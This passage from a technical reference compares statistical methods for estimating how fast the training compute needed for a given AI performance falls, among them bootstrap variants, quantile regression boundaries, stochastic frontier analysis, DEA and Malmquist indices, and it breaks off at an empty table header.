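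One remedy is to draw fewer models than the dataset contains, which statisticians call the m-out-of-n bootstrap. In *moonboot*, Dalitz and Lögler (2024) recommend drawing without repeats because this works under weaker conditions. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) cites conditions under which drawing with repeats also works for a sample's maximum. If a researcher draws 10 models out of 100 without repeats, only 10% of the samples contain the record-holder, so the record varies much more from sample to sample.

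The researcher then has to scale the variation down, because the best of 10 models is less stable than the best of 100. If models are spread evenly just above a hard limit, the typical distance between the best model and the limit is inversely proportional to the number of models. Suppose the full dataset has 100 models, and 97.5% of the samples of 10 have a record within 0.30 orders of magnitude of the full dataset's record. Dividing by 10, best practice probably lies no more than 0.03 orders of magnitude below the full record. Unlike the ordinary bootstrap interval, this one extends below the full record, where the limit must be.

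Dalitz and Lögler warn that the user must know the right scaling and that the result depends on how many models each sample contains. Both are serious problems for AI data. The scaling depends on how closely models cluster near best practice, and noise in the compute figures obscures the limit. The method also assumes independent draws from one distribution, but AI models improve over time and often build on each other. The samples would also be very small. If compute varied purely by chance, nine models drawn from the 80 in Scher's largest group would include only about three records.

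A more practical approach is to simulate the errors in compute. The researcher adds a random error to each model's log compute, with larger errors for less certain figures, then finds the record-holders again and refits the line. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range of rates. Finding the record-holders again each time is essential because the errors affect which models hold the records.

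Suppose each figure in the nine-model example has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the researcher fits a line through the lowest figure in each year, about 95% of the estimated rates fall between 1.2× and 7.5× a year. Fitting the line through the yearly means narrows the range to 1.1× to 3.2×. Factor-of-two errors therefore make three years of records almost useless for distinguishing slow progress from fast.

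The average record-based slope in this example corresponds to 3.0× a year, slightly below the true 3.2×. In year 0, the second-best model is only 0.4 orders of magnitude behind the best, so errors sometimes give it the record and lower the average record by about 0.04. By year 2 the gap is 1.0, and errors in the second-best figure hardly matter. Random errors therefore make record-based progress look too fast when more models come close to best practice over time, and too slow when the others fall behind.

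Real compute figures already contain errors, so adding simulated ones pushes the simulated records too low. Models from the same developer may also share errors, as Anthropic's seem to, and a simulation that draws each model's error separately would leave this out. Researchers can include shared errors by drawing one error for each developer as well as one for each model.

Researchers can also test the method on artificial data with a known rate of progress, as Whitfill did for whole-sample regression. The artificial models would have the same release dates as the real ones, with realistic shortfalls, errors and missing figures. If the true rate is 3× a year and the record-based method typically returns 6×, a real estimate of 6× is weak evidence of anything faster than 3×. The test's reliability depends on its assumptions about shortfall and noise, but it can cover sample size, compute errors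 and missing models together.

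## Quantile regression near the edge of the data

Quantile regression is a compromise between tracking records, which each depend on a single model, and averaging all models, including the badly tuned ones. It fits a curve so that a chosen share of models, such as 98%, falls on or below it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied it to about 7,000 versions of language models. The curve for hard mathematics kept advancing, but the curves for four other tests barely moved between mid-2024 and early 2025. Taken literally, those four results mean that efficiency did not improve at all, which is hard to reconcile with estimates that it improves 3× or more a year.

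### An unequal penalty

Least squares puts a curve through the middle of the data because errors in both directions cost the same. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, showed that unequal costs put the curve somewhere else. Let r be a model's actual score minus the score that the curve predicts, and let τ be the chosen quantile. The cost of each error is

τ·r if the prediction is too low
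(1 − τ)·|r| if the prediction is too high

Quantile regression minimizes the pinball loss. At the 98% quantile, a prediction that is 0.1 too low adds 0.098 to the loss, and one that is 0.1 too high adds only 0.002. Because the loss penalizes the first error 49 times as heavily, the best-fitting curve lies above most of the data.

A short calculation shows where it stops. Suppose a share s of the models lies above the curve, and someone raises the whole curve by a tiny amount δ. The cost falls by 0.98δ for each model above the curve and rises by 0.02δ for each model below it, so the average cost changes by

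0.02·(1 − s)·δ − 0.98·s·δ = (0.02 − s)·δ

Raising the curve reduces the loss as long as more than 2% of models are above it and increases the loss once fewer than 2% are, so the loss is lowest when exactly 2% are above. How far above they are makes no difference, so one extremely high score pulls the curve up no more than a score just above the curve does.

At the 50% quantile, quantile regression weights errors above and below the curve equally, and the curve runs through the median. Economists have used other quantiles to study chief executives' pay and infant birthweight, two of the examples in *Quantile Regression* (Koenker and Hallock, 2001).

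### Between the average and the record

The nine invented models introduced at the start show how the choice of quantile changes a trend. The regression line predicts log compute from the date, so the most efficient models, which use the least compute, are at the low quantiles.

| Quantile of compute | Models on the line | Fall per year | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Best in each year | 0.50 | 3.2× |
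| 33% to 67% | Middle in each year | 0.20 | 1.6× |
| Above 67% | Worst in each year | 0.10 | 1.3× |

If the gap between good and bad models had stayed the same, the three fitted lines would be parallel. Fitting several quantiles therefore shows whether the models are spreading out, which a single trend through the mean or the records cannot show.

At the most extreme quantile, quantile regression becomes a record-based method. *Extremal quantile regression* (Chernozhukov, 2005) describes this limiting case, in which the fit is an envelope with every data point on one side. A straight envelope is usually determined by just two AI models, so an error in either one can tilt it. A less extreme quantile gives a curve that follows best practice less closely but depends on more models.

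### Boundaries for open models

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that closed in March 2025. They also tested about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026.

Most of these models are adaptations, which developers make by taking a pretrained base model, such as Llama 3 8B, and training it further to follow instructions or solve problems. Every adaptation has the same compute figure as its base model, however much further training it had.

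For each benchmark, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98% quantile of scores:

score = y₀ + L·σ(a + b·c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

As log compute c increases, the curve rises from a floor of y₀ towards a ceiling of y₀ + L. The slope b is constrained to be non-negative, so more compute cannot lower the boundary. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimated boundaries were 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 70% on BBH (varied reasoning problems), 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, 53% on MUSR (multi-step reasoning) and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science).

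The pinball loss has a sharp corner at zero, which makes it awkward to minimise, so the researchers used a smooth version:

(1/κ)·ln(1 + e^(κr)) − (1 − τ)·r, with κ = 50

For errors of 0.1, the penalties are almost unchanged, at 0.098 for models above the curve and 0.002 for models below it. Close to the curve, however, smoothing causes models slightly below the curve to pull it up too, so the boundary is somewhat higher than the true 98% quantile. For example, if the number of models above a given score falls by 63% for every extra 3 percentage points, only about 1% of models are above the smoothed curve instead of 2%.

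### Why not fit the maximum?

Zhang and colleagues give several reasons against fitting a curve through the best score in each compute range. One is that the number of models differs a lot between ranges and periods, so a range with many models would look more capable than it is.

A maximum can also come from a model whose score may not reflect a real improvement. One adaptation of Llama 3.2 1B, "Benchmaxx", scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH, while the next-best adaptations of the same base model scored 36% and 8%. Benchmaxx's BBH score is well above the 70% boundary for 10^24 FLOP. The researchers did not investigate the cause, but they point out that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, while an isolated spike may come from leaked questions or training for the test. In a record-based series, this model could hold the record for years.

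They also argue that a curve through maxima makes no testable prediction, whereas a 98% boundary predicts that 2% of comparable models will exceed it. They add that the curve through maxima describes the luckiest result anyone has had, while someone planning a training run wants to know what a competent team can reliably achieve.

These reasons are good when planning a budget but weaker when measuring best practice, because a new method may appear in only one or two models at first. A 98% boundary will largely miss it until other developers adopt it.

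### Testing the boundary on later models

To see whether the boundaries last, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the other three were the quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next one.

The main measure was calibration error, the average difference between 98% and the share of models on or below the curve in each compute range. It was 2.2 percentage points for the S-shaped curve and 3.6 for a baseline that predicts the same score at every level of compute.

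The 2.2-point calibration error is weak evidence of a good fit, because a curve drawn above every model would have 100% of models below it and so an error of exactly 2 points. The pinball loss is a better test because it also penalises a curve for being needlessly high. The S-shaped curve had a pinball loss of 0.00493, compared with 0.00623 for the baseline, so knowing the compute reduced the loss by about a fifth. A more flexible curve scored 0.00492, which suggests that the S shape is not a serious restriction.

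On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of new models below the old boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. On MATH, more new models than expected exceeded the boundary. The same was true to a lesser extent on IFEval, mainly between the first two periods.

The newly tested models showed a similar pattern over a longer period. Except on MATH, the leaderboard boundaries generally stayed above the best scores of models released up to March 2026. The MATH boundary advanced mainly among high-compute models, with little sign of improvement among smaller ones.

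The researchers also varied κ from 20 to 1,000 and a penalty on the curve's parameters from 0.0001 to 0.1. Results for BBH and MATH barely changed except under the largest penalty. They did not test quantiles other than 98%, although the choice of quantile affects what the curve measures far more than the smoothing does.

### From a boundary shift to compute saved

The boundaries show how scores changed at a given compute. An efficiency trend needs the reverse, the change in compute at a given score. To get it, a researcher can solve the equation for c:

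c = [ln(p / (1 − p)) − a] / b, where p = (score − y₀) / L

Doing this for the old and new boundaries gives two values of c, and their difference is the saving in orders of magnitude. Dividing this difference by the years between the boundaries gives g.

If only *a* changes between the two fits, the curve moves sideways by (new *a* − old *a*) / *b*, and the saving is the same at every score. If the shape changes too, the saving depends on the score.

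Zhang and colleagues plot their curves but do not list the fitted parameters, so the next table uses invented ones. The two boundaries are a year apart, and c is measured from 10^24 FLOP. Both boundaries have y₀ = 0. The old boundary has L = 0.8, a = 0 and b = 1.5. The new one has L = 0.9, a = 0.2 and b = 2, so it has moved most at high compute, as the MATH boundary did.

| Score | Old compute (log10 FLOP) | New compute (log10 FLOP) | Gain in a year |
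|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.27 | 23.27 | 1.0× |
| 40% | 24.00 | 23.79 | 1.6× |
| 60% | 24.73 | 24.25 | 3.1× |
| 70% | 25.30 | 24.53 | 5.9× |
| 85% | Out of reach | 25.32 | No finite figure |

A single pair of boundaries can therefore imply no progress or almost 6× a year, depending on the score at which the shift is measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found in controlled experiments that the measured gain similarly depended on scale, and also on the older method used for comparison. A researcher who reports one rate from a boundary shift should state the score they used.

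For small shifts, a shortcut is to divide the rise in the score by the slope of the curve. For example, Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods raise capability on their index by about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, which corresponds to their estimated gain of about 6× a year.

The conversion breaks down when the boundary is nearly flat. If ten times the compute raises the boundary by only 1 point, a 1-point rise looks like a tenfold gain in efficiency, even though a few leaked questions could produce the same rise. On an older version of the leaderboard, Zhang and colleagues found that by the third period extra compute brought little or no improvement on any benchmark except MMLU. Converting shifts on those flat curves would give enormous but meaningless efficiency gains.

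The direction of the fit also matters, because a curve with 2% of models above it at each level of compute does not necessarily have 2% of models to its left at each score. Someone who mainly wants an efficiency trend could avoid the conversion by fitting a low quantile of compute directly, with score and date as inputs.

### What a stable boundary implies

If the boundary for a test has not moved, the pretraining compute needed for a top score has not fallen, and g is zero. For MMLU-Pro, this agrees with the flat average efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between their last two periods. It is also evidence, at least for open models, that the gap between best practice and the average was not widening during that time.

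But the test from one quarter to the next could miss a lot of progress. Suppose, as before, that the number of models above a given score falls by 63% for every 3 points, and that ten times the compute raises the boundary by 10 points. If the boundary rose by 2 points in a quarter, the share of new models above the old one would rise from 2% to 4%, still within the margin of 2 percentage points. That 2-point rise is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.6, so four such quarters would amount to a gain of more than 6× in a year.

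The longer comparison is stronger evidence. A gain of 6× a year would have raised the boundary by about 8 points by early 2026, and many new models should have exceeded the old boundary. A gain of 2× a year would have raised it by only 3 points, which could easily have gone unnoticed, especially as the smoothing had already placed the old curve a little too high.

Developers' choices may also have hidden some progress. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, for models with 13 billion parameters, the MMLU-Pro boundary rose from 15% to 52% between the earliest and latest dates in their data. Since the boundary for a given amount of compute was stable, the rise probably occurred because later models of this size were trained on more text and so used more compute. If this extra training became more common, it could have offset the savings from better methods and kept the compute boundary stable.

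Counting only pretraining compute creates an error in the other direction, because later training also takes compute and its share has probably grown. If it has, the total compute behind a top score on the four stable tests rose. On MATH, some of the apparent saving in pretraining may be compute that developers moved to a later stage.

Compute used to answer questions is also missing. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that, on a hard subset of GPQA, a model can match one with ten times its training compute by generating 1.6 million tokens instead of about 111,000. So a method that teaches models to reason for longer could move the boundary by an order of magnitude without making pretraining more efficient.

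### How many models are enough?

Very few models determine a boundary near the edge. In the 2024 regression by Ho and colleagues, about five of the 231 language models would lie beyond a 98% boundary. That is far too few under a rule of thumb from *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009), by which ordinary confidence intervals are reliable only if the number of observations beyond the boundary is at least 15 to 20 times the number of coefficients. A more cautious version requires 30 times.

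The simple equation y = a + b·c + d·t has three coefficients, so the 231 models give a score of about 1.5 at the 98% quantile. Reaching 15 at that quantile would take 2,250 models. With 231, the highest quantile that reaches 15 is roughly 80%. Separate constants for developers worsen the problem, because each constant depends on the few boundary models from that developer.

Even the dataset of Zhang and colleagues is too small once they divide it by period. Their list of common base models accounts for 436 models in the first period and 1,115 in the last, so about 9 and 22 models should lie beyond the boundary, or about 2 and 6 for each of the curve's four parameters. The models are also far from independent. In the first period, 299 of the 436 came from two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and so had only two levels of compute.

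Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, review ways to get valid confidence intervals from few observations. One adapts the m-out-of-n bootstrap to fitted curves. For 231 models, they suggest samples of about 65. The researcher would fit a 93% boundary in each sample, so that about five models lie beyond it, the same number as in the full data. The method assumes that extreme results do not cluster. This assumption often fails for AI models, because a successful recipe soon leads to several very good models.

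They also recommend calculating ordinary intervals alongside the specialised ones, since a large difference between them suggests that the data are too sparse. In their example, which estimated seven coefficients from 1,738 daily returns on Citigroup shares, the ordinary intervals were often too narrow below the 5% quantile.

If the rule of thumb gives a result below 1, Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest estimating a less extreme boundary and extrapolating outwards. This requires assuming how quickly models become rarer near the edge. For AI models, that is close to assuming how far the best ones are from best practice.

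### Choosing a quantile

Every quantile gives the same rate if the spread of models is constant, but quantiles closer to the efficient edge give higher rates if the spread grows. The next table assumes that log compute at a fixed score is normally distributed, with a mean that falls by 0.4 a year and a standard deviation that grows by 0.1 a year.

| Share of models at or beyond the boundary | Fall per year | Gain per year |
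|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 2.5× |
| 25% | 0.47 | 2.9× |
| 10% | 0.53 | 3.4× |
| 2% | 0.61 | 4.0× |
| 0.1% | 0.71 | 5.1× |

Each of these rates correctly describes a different group of models, so a researcher should report several quantiles, stopping where too few models remain. If the rate is still rising at the last quantile reported, best practice is probably improving faster than any of the boundaries. The choice of quantile would hardly matter if the standard deviation grew by only 0.01 a year, since the 2% boundary would then give 2.6×.

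Boundaries fitted separately can also cross. In the nine-model example, the lines for the best and middle models meet 16 months before the first year. Before that, the "best" line lies above the middle one, which is impossible. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, attribute such crossings to estimation error or to a curve of the wrong shape. They sort the predicted values at each point so that the 98% boundary is never below the 90% one, and prove that this brings the estimates closer to the true quantiles. But a crossing within the range of the data is also a sign that the rates near the edge are unreliable, and sorting doesn't fix this because it adds no data there.

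### Who publishes still matters

A quantile has a clear advantage over a record because adding models of the same quality doesn't systematically move it. But adding weaker models does move a quantile, while leaving the record unchanged. Suppose hobbyists double the number of models by releasing weak adaptations. The top 2% of the enlarged group is then the top 4% of the original one. If log compute at a fixed score has a standard deviation of 0.6, the boundary rises by 0.18 orders of magnitude, and the best models seem to need 1.5 times as much compute as before.

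This could have affected the leaderboard, where the number of models built on common base models more than doubled between the first period and the last. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary describes only the models they observed, and that a rare but better kind of model could lie above it.

The leaderboard covered only open-weight models, so most of the models from the most advanced companies are missing. When the researchers fitted separate boundaries to leading models with known or estimated compute, scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond. They found no such pattern on MATH or on a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition, so there is no slope to convert better scores on those two benchmarks into compute saved.

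Quantile regression doesn't solve Whitfill's selection problem either, because developers' choices of compute can also distort the slope of a boundary.

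## Frontier methods from production economics

Like AI models, firms such as farms and banks vary in how efficiently they turn inputs into outputs, and only the best come close to what current technology allows. Since the 1950s, economists have developed several methods for estimating that limit. These methods also suit AI data, with training compute as the input and performance as the output, but no published study appears to use them to estimate how fast the training compute needed for a given performance falls. The closest studies track the price of using models.

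### Separating shortfall from noise

Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, gave each firm two error terms. One is noise, such as weather or measurement error, which follows a bell curve and can go in either direction. The other is inefficiency, which can only lower output and is usually modeled as half-normal, the shape of one side of a bell curve. Economists call this approach stochastic frontier analysis.

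When compute is the quantity to explain, inefficiency raises it, and the model is the equation from the start of this reference:

c = f(y) − g·t + u + v

Researchers see only the sum of shortfall (u) and noise (v). But noise is symmetric, so any skew in the sum must come from shortfall. If the half-normal distribution has scale σ, its mean is 0.80σ, its variance is 0.36σ², and its average cubed distance from the mean is 0.218σ³. A researcher can then separate the two in four steps:

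1. Fit an ordinary regression and collect the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted log compute.
2. Average the cubed residuals. Noise contributes nothing to this on average, so a result of 0.047 means that 0.218σ³ = 0.047 and σ is 0.6.
3. Calculate the variance of the residuals. If it is 0.22, shortfall accounts for 0.36 × 0.6², or 0.13. The remaining 0.09 is noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.
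4. Lower the regression line by the mean shortfall, 0.80 × 0.6, or 0.48.

In this example, the average model uses three times as much compute as best practice requires.

Aigner and colleagues mentioned this shortcut but mainly used maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. This method did poorly with small samples. In simulations with 100 observations and slightly more noise than inefficiency, its estimates of σ² averaged 0.29, about half the true value of 0.55.

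### When the frontier changes the rate

If the shortfall has the same distribution at every date and scale, an ordinary regression gives the correct g, and the frontier is the regression line moved down. Aigner and colleagues note that, in large samples, least squares correctly estimates every coefficient except the constant.

They found this pattern in data on the metals industry in 28 US states. The labour coefficient was 0.917 in an ordinary regression and 0.911 in the stochastic frontier, while the constant rose from 0.915 to 0.960. They found little inefficiency, though, perhaps because state averages hide differences between plants.

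The choice between a regression and a frontier therefore changes the estimated rate only if shortfall varies with time or compute. To correct for a change over time, the researcher has to let σ depend on the date. Suppose σ grows from 0.5 to 1.0 over three years, so that the mean shortfall grows from 0.40 to 0.80, or 0.13 a year. If the regression line falls by 0.40 a year (2.5×), best practice improves by 0.53 a year (3.4×). With a single σ for all dates, the four steps would lower the line by the same amount everywhere and leave the rate at 2.5×.

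The skew of the residuals can also show whether such a correction is needed. If the residuals spread out over time but stay symmetric, the noise has probably grown (for example, because fewer developers disclose their compute), and the regression's slope may be right without the correction.

A frontier could avoid the selection problem that Whitfill raised, that developers choose their compute to suit the quality of their methods. In *Assignment at the Frontier*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2025) prove that the highest output at each level of input identifies the frontier, even if average inefficiency varies with the input. The proof requires some firms at every input level to come arbitrarily close to full efficiency. If the best firms at every level fall short by the same amount, the estimated frontier is too low but has the right shape.

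For AI, some developer would have to be near best practice at every date and every level of compute. That is doubtful at the highest levels of compute, where the only model may be one like Grok 3. Noise is another obstacle, which Ben-Moshe and Genesove deal with by observing the same firms repeatedly and assuming that each firm's inefficiency stays constant. Researchers could follow AI developers in the same way, but would then have to assume that no developer catches up or falls behind.

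### When the residuals skew the wrong way

A few very wasteful models should give the residuals a long tail towards high compute. Sometimes the long tail is on the efficient side instead. The average cubed residual is then negative, so no positive σ can make 0.218σ³ equal to it. The best available estimate of σ is zero, which puts the frontier on the regression line and makes every model appear to be at best practice, apart from noise.

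This happens with the nine invented models. In year 2, their residuals from the regression line are −0.87, 0.13 and 0.73, so the most efficient model is the furthest from the line. The average cubed residual over all nine models is −0.04. The four steps would show no shortfall and give the regression's rate of 1.8× a year, but best practice improves by 3.2× a year, and six of the nine models fall short of it, one by a factor of 40.

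In a small dataset, one model with badly underestimated compute could cause the same failure. The assumed distribution of the noise also matters. In *Nonparametric Tests of Tail Behavior in Stochastic Frontier Models*, Horrace and Wang (2020) tested data on 6,100 US banks and rejected the usual assumption of normally distributed noise, because extreme errors were too common. Compute figures may have the same problem if most are roughly right and a few are wrong by a factor of ten.

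*Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier* (2026) proposes calculating how wrong such assumptions can be before a conclusion fails. According to the paper, work on stochastic frontiers has largely lacked this kind of sensitivity analysis.

### Envelopes that allow no noise

Other frontier methods treat every data point as exact. The simplest is the free disposal hull. With compute as the only input and score as the only output, its frontier at a given score is the lowest compute used by any model that scored at least that high. Scher's record series are therefore free disposal hulls, updated as new models come out. A model's efficiency is the frontier compute at its score divided by its own compute. An efficiency of 0.25 means that another model scored at least as high with a quarter of the compute.

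Data envelopment analysis (DEA) also assumes that mixtures of observed producers are possible, so it joins the best ones with straight lines. Suppose one model scores 40 with 1 × 10^23 FLOP, another scores 60 with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and a third scores 50 with 8 × 10^23 FLOP. On the free disposal hull, the third model is fully efficient, because the only other model that reaches 50 used more compute. DEA compares the third model with an equal mixture of the other two, which would score 50 with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and gives it an efficiency of 0.63.

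Mixtures make sense for the cost of answering questions, because a user can send half the questions to each model. They make less sense for training compute, because someone has to train both models in full, which takes a total of 10 × 10^23 FLOP. The free disposal hull is therefore the safer choice for training compute.

One wrong figure can move either frontier a long way. If someone records only a tenth of the true compute for the best of the nine models in year 2, the measured efficiency of the other two models from that year falls tenfold.

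A few extreme points can substantially change the fit of an envelope with a fixed shape. In US farm data that Aigner and colleagues re-examined, the labour coefficient was 0.60 when every observation had to lie on or below the envelope, 0.33 when 2% could lie above it, and 0.27 when 3% could. An ordinary regression gave 0.19. Allowing a small share of points above the envelope resembles fitting a quantile boundary, but Aigner and colleagues object that the choice of share is essentially arbitrary.

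An extreme point may be a real achievement, but *Robustness and inference in nonparametric partial-frontier modeling* argues that it is prudent not to let a few points determine the frontier when we don't know whether the measurements are accurate.

### The expected best of a fixed number

Cazals, Florens and Simar (2001), in *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation*, proposed a partial frontier. Instead of the best producer in the whole sample, it uses the best that one would expect among m producers drawn at random. Sort the n models that reach a given score by log compute, from x₁ (the lowest) to xₙ. If the same model can come up more than once, then

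expected best = x₁ + the sum of (1 − j/n)^m · (xⱼ₊₁ − xⱼ), for j from 1 to n − 1

In year 2 of the nine-model example, the three models are at 23.0, 24.0 and 24.6. With m = 2, the expected best is 23.0 + (2/3)² × 1.0 + (1/3)² × 0.6, or 23.51. The next table uses only the models released in each year, so that old models don't make the estimated frontier worse.

| m | Year 0 | Year 2 | Fall per year | Gain per year |
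|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 24.40 | 23.87 | 0.27 | 1.8× |
| 2 | 24.22 | 23.51 | 0.36 | 2.3× |
| 3 | 24.13 | 23.32 | 0.41 | 2.6× |
| 10 | 24.01 | 23.02 | 0.49 | 3.1× |
| Unlimited (the record) | 24.00 | 23.00 | 0.50 | 3.2× |

Keeping m fixed removes most of the advantage of a growing sample. In the earlier example of chance variation, going from 10 models to 100 lowered the record by 0.29 orders of magnitude, but it would lower the expected best of 10 draws by only about 0.06. That small fall occurs only because drawing the same model twice adds nothing, and repeats are more common in a small group. If the researcher draws without repeats, there is no fall on average.

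Errors in compute figures also affect the partial frontier less than the record. With 100 models and m = 10, the lowest compute figure has a weight of about 10% in the partial frontier. If that figure is ten times too low, the partial frontier falls by 0.1 orders of magnitude, while the record falls by up to 1.0. For a fixed m, the partial frontier estimate is also approximately normally distributed in large samples, so ordinary confidence intervals work for it, though not for a record.

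No single m is correct. Cazals and colleagues applied the method to the labour costs and mail volumes of about 10,000 French post offices. With m = 30, 27% of the offices were more efficient than the partial frontier, and with m = 50 about 10% were. For AI models, the year with the fewest models limits the choice of m. A researcher with eight models from one year and 80 from another can't compare the expected best of 30 from each year without drawing many of the eight repeatedly.

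### Splitting progress in two

The Malmquist index compares a producer's productivity at two dates. *Assessment of Technical Efficiency in the Moroccan Public Hospital Network* (2024) traces it to a 1953 paper by Malmquist that other economists later combined with DEA. *Continuous models combining slacks-based measures of efficiency and super-efficiency* (2024) explains that the index is the product of two factors. Frontier shift is how far best practice moved, and catch-up is how far the producer moved relative to it. A value above 1 means progress, and one below 1 means decline.

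In orders of magnitude of compute, the factors become a sum:

model's gain = frontier's gain − growth in the model's shortfall

In the nine-model example, the middle model improves from 24.4 to 24.0 between year 0 and year 2, a gain of 0.4. The frontier improves from 24.0 to 23.0, a gain of 1.0. The middle model's shortfall therefore grows by 0.6, from 0.4 to 1.0, and subtracting that increase from the frontier's gain gives the middle model's gain of 0.4. Expressed as factors, a tenfold frontier shift multiplied by a catch-up of 0.25 gives an overall gain of 2.5×.

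The total is more reliable than its parts. If the compute recorded for the best model in year 2 is ten times too low, the frontier appears to gain 2.0 and the middle model appears to lose 1.6, but the total is still 0.4.

A firm usually exists in both years and can become more efficient, but a trained model does not get more efficient after its release, so the "middle model" is a different model each year that holds the same rank. With real data, a researcher could compare models of the same rank or follow a developer from one model to the next. The two models would usually differ in performance as well, and the frontier may have shifted by different amounts at the old and new scores. The standard index takes the geometric mean of these two shifts.

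According to a survey listed in RePEc's *nep-eff New Economics Papers* (2026), researchers can now compute confidence intervals for the index and its two factors, but wrong assumptions about how the data arose can lead to wrong conclusions.

### Applications to AI models

Most studies that apply these methods to AI compare models at a single point in time. An early example, *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis* (Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues, 2022), used DEA to find which of 14 language models best balanced performance against resources such as computing time and memory. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) used energy, water and carbon measures as inputs and a benchmark index as the output. It rated each model using the weights that best suited each of the other models as well as the weights that best suited the model itself, because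 a model rated only on its own best weights can look better than it is.

*CP-Agent* (2026) applied DEA to methods for solving programming problems with one DeepSeek model, using cost per problem as the input and the share solved at the first attempt as the output. Three methods were on the frontier, including the paper's own method and the unmodified base model. This version of DEA always counts the cheapest and the most accurate methods as efficient, so being on the frontier may mean little.

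Epoch AI fitted a stochastic frontier to response times rather than to AI efficiency, using the time four GPT and Claude models took to begin answering prompts of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. It modelled each response time as a smooth function of prompt length, plus symmetric noise and a delay that could only be positive, such as time spent in a queue. Two other estimators gave curves of the same shape at slightly different levels, as theory predicts if delays don't depend much on prompt length. Response times grew faster than prompt length for the GPT models and roughly in proportion to it for the Claude models. To separate noise from delay, Epoch AI had to set the amount of noise in advance from the unusually fast responses, because the fit could otherwise shrink it towards zero.

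Two studies use prices to track a frontier over time. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of one attempt at a problem by the chance of success. If an attempt costs 2 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, the cost per correct answer is 8 cents. The frontier is the lowest such cost among the available models and a human expert. Between May 2024 and February 2025, it roughly halved every few months for complex quantitative problems. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the average cost was $14.01 with GPT-4o and an expert available, and $2.03 with the later o3-mini and an expert. The paper cites the stochastic frontier literature but takes a plain minimum with no noise term, so its estimate is record-based.

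*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) comes closest to the analysis needed for training compute. It used DEA with price as the input and a quality score as the output, then calculated Malmquist indices for three periods.

| Period | Catch-up | Frontier shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to early 2024 | 0.73 | 2.91 | 2.13 |
| Early 2024 to late 2024 | 0.99 | 4.13 | 4.11 |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

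Taken at face value, the estimates show that the frontier improved 12-fold over 2.75 years, while typical models lost about a quarter of their efficiency relative to it, almost all of it in the first year. A trend through all models therefore understates progress in best practice, but the gap is modest. The frontier improved by about 2.5× a year and the total by 2.2×.

There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. In Du's snapshot of 318 models from March 2026, only two were on the frontier, both from the company Liquid and priced at $0.01 per million tokens. Du's main version of DEA assumes that quality scales in proportion to price, so much better models can be measured against a very cheap one. If such cheap models also set the frontier in 2025, the frontier would not have moved as long as their prices did not change, however much cheaper good models became.

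That would explain the implausible result that the frontier did not move at all in the last period. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by 5× to 10× a year. Du also reports that the cost of equivalent quality fell by 99.3%, a factor of about 140, from early 2023 to late 2025, but the three Malmquist totals multiply to only 9.

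Even a reliable price frontier would not measure training efficiency, because prices also depend on hardware, profit margins and the computation needed to run a model. A price war can move the frontier even if no developer has found a better way to train models.

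## How far the choice moves the rate within one dataset

The 2024 regression on language models gives a gain of about 3× a year, and Scher's record series give 16× to 60×. These studies cover different years and measure performance differently, so the gap between them does not show how much the choice of models matters. A fairer test changes only which models count within one dataset. In the few studies that allow this, keeping only the record-setters typically makes the yearly gain 1.3 to 2 times as large, and in one case nearly four times. Changing the assumed effect of compute on capability can matter more. In the dataset with the most detailed results, it moves the gain from 4× to 20× a year.

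### Scoring the methods behind each model

Ho and colleagues start from their combined index, which gives every model a single capability number, y. They then split that number into a part due to compute and a part due to methods:

y = k·ln C + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same. Here b is a score for the quality of a model's algorithms and data, although it stood for the compute coefficient in earlier equations.

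Estimates of the slope k within three families of Llama models averaged 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. At that slope, going from GPT-4's 1.60 to GPT-5's 2.65 with unchanged methods would take roughly 500 times the compute.

A model's b is its capability minus k·ln C. GPT-5, for example, scores 0.14 higher than Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the compute, so its b is higher by 0.14 + 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.41.

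Among models on the capability frontier, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year's rise lowers the ln C needed to reach the same capability by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or 5.9, each year, which Ho and colleagues round to 6, and it halves every 4.7 months.

They also fitted the trend to only the models that had the highest b when they were released, which excludes record-holders that relied on brute force. The resulting rate was about 9× a year, or a halving time of 3.8 months.

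### Two frontiers and three slopes

The table repeats both estimates with the slope from each family alone. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Source of the slope | k | Yearly rise in b, capability frontier | Gain per year, capability frontier | Gain per year, highest b |
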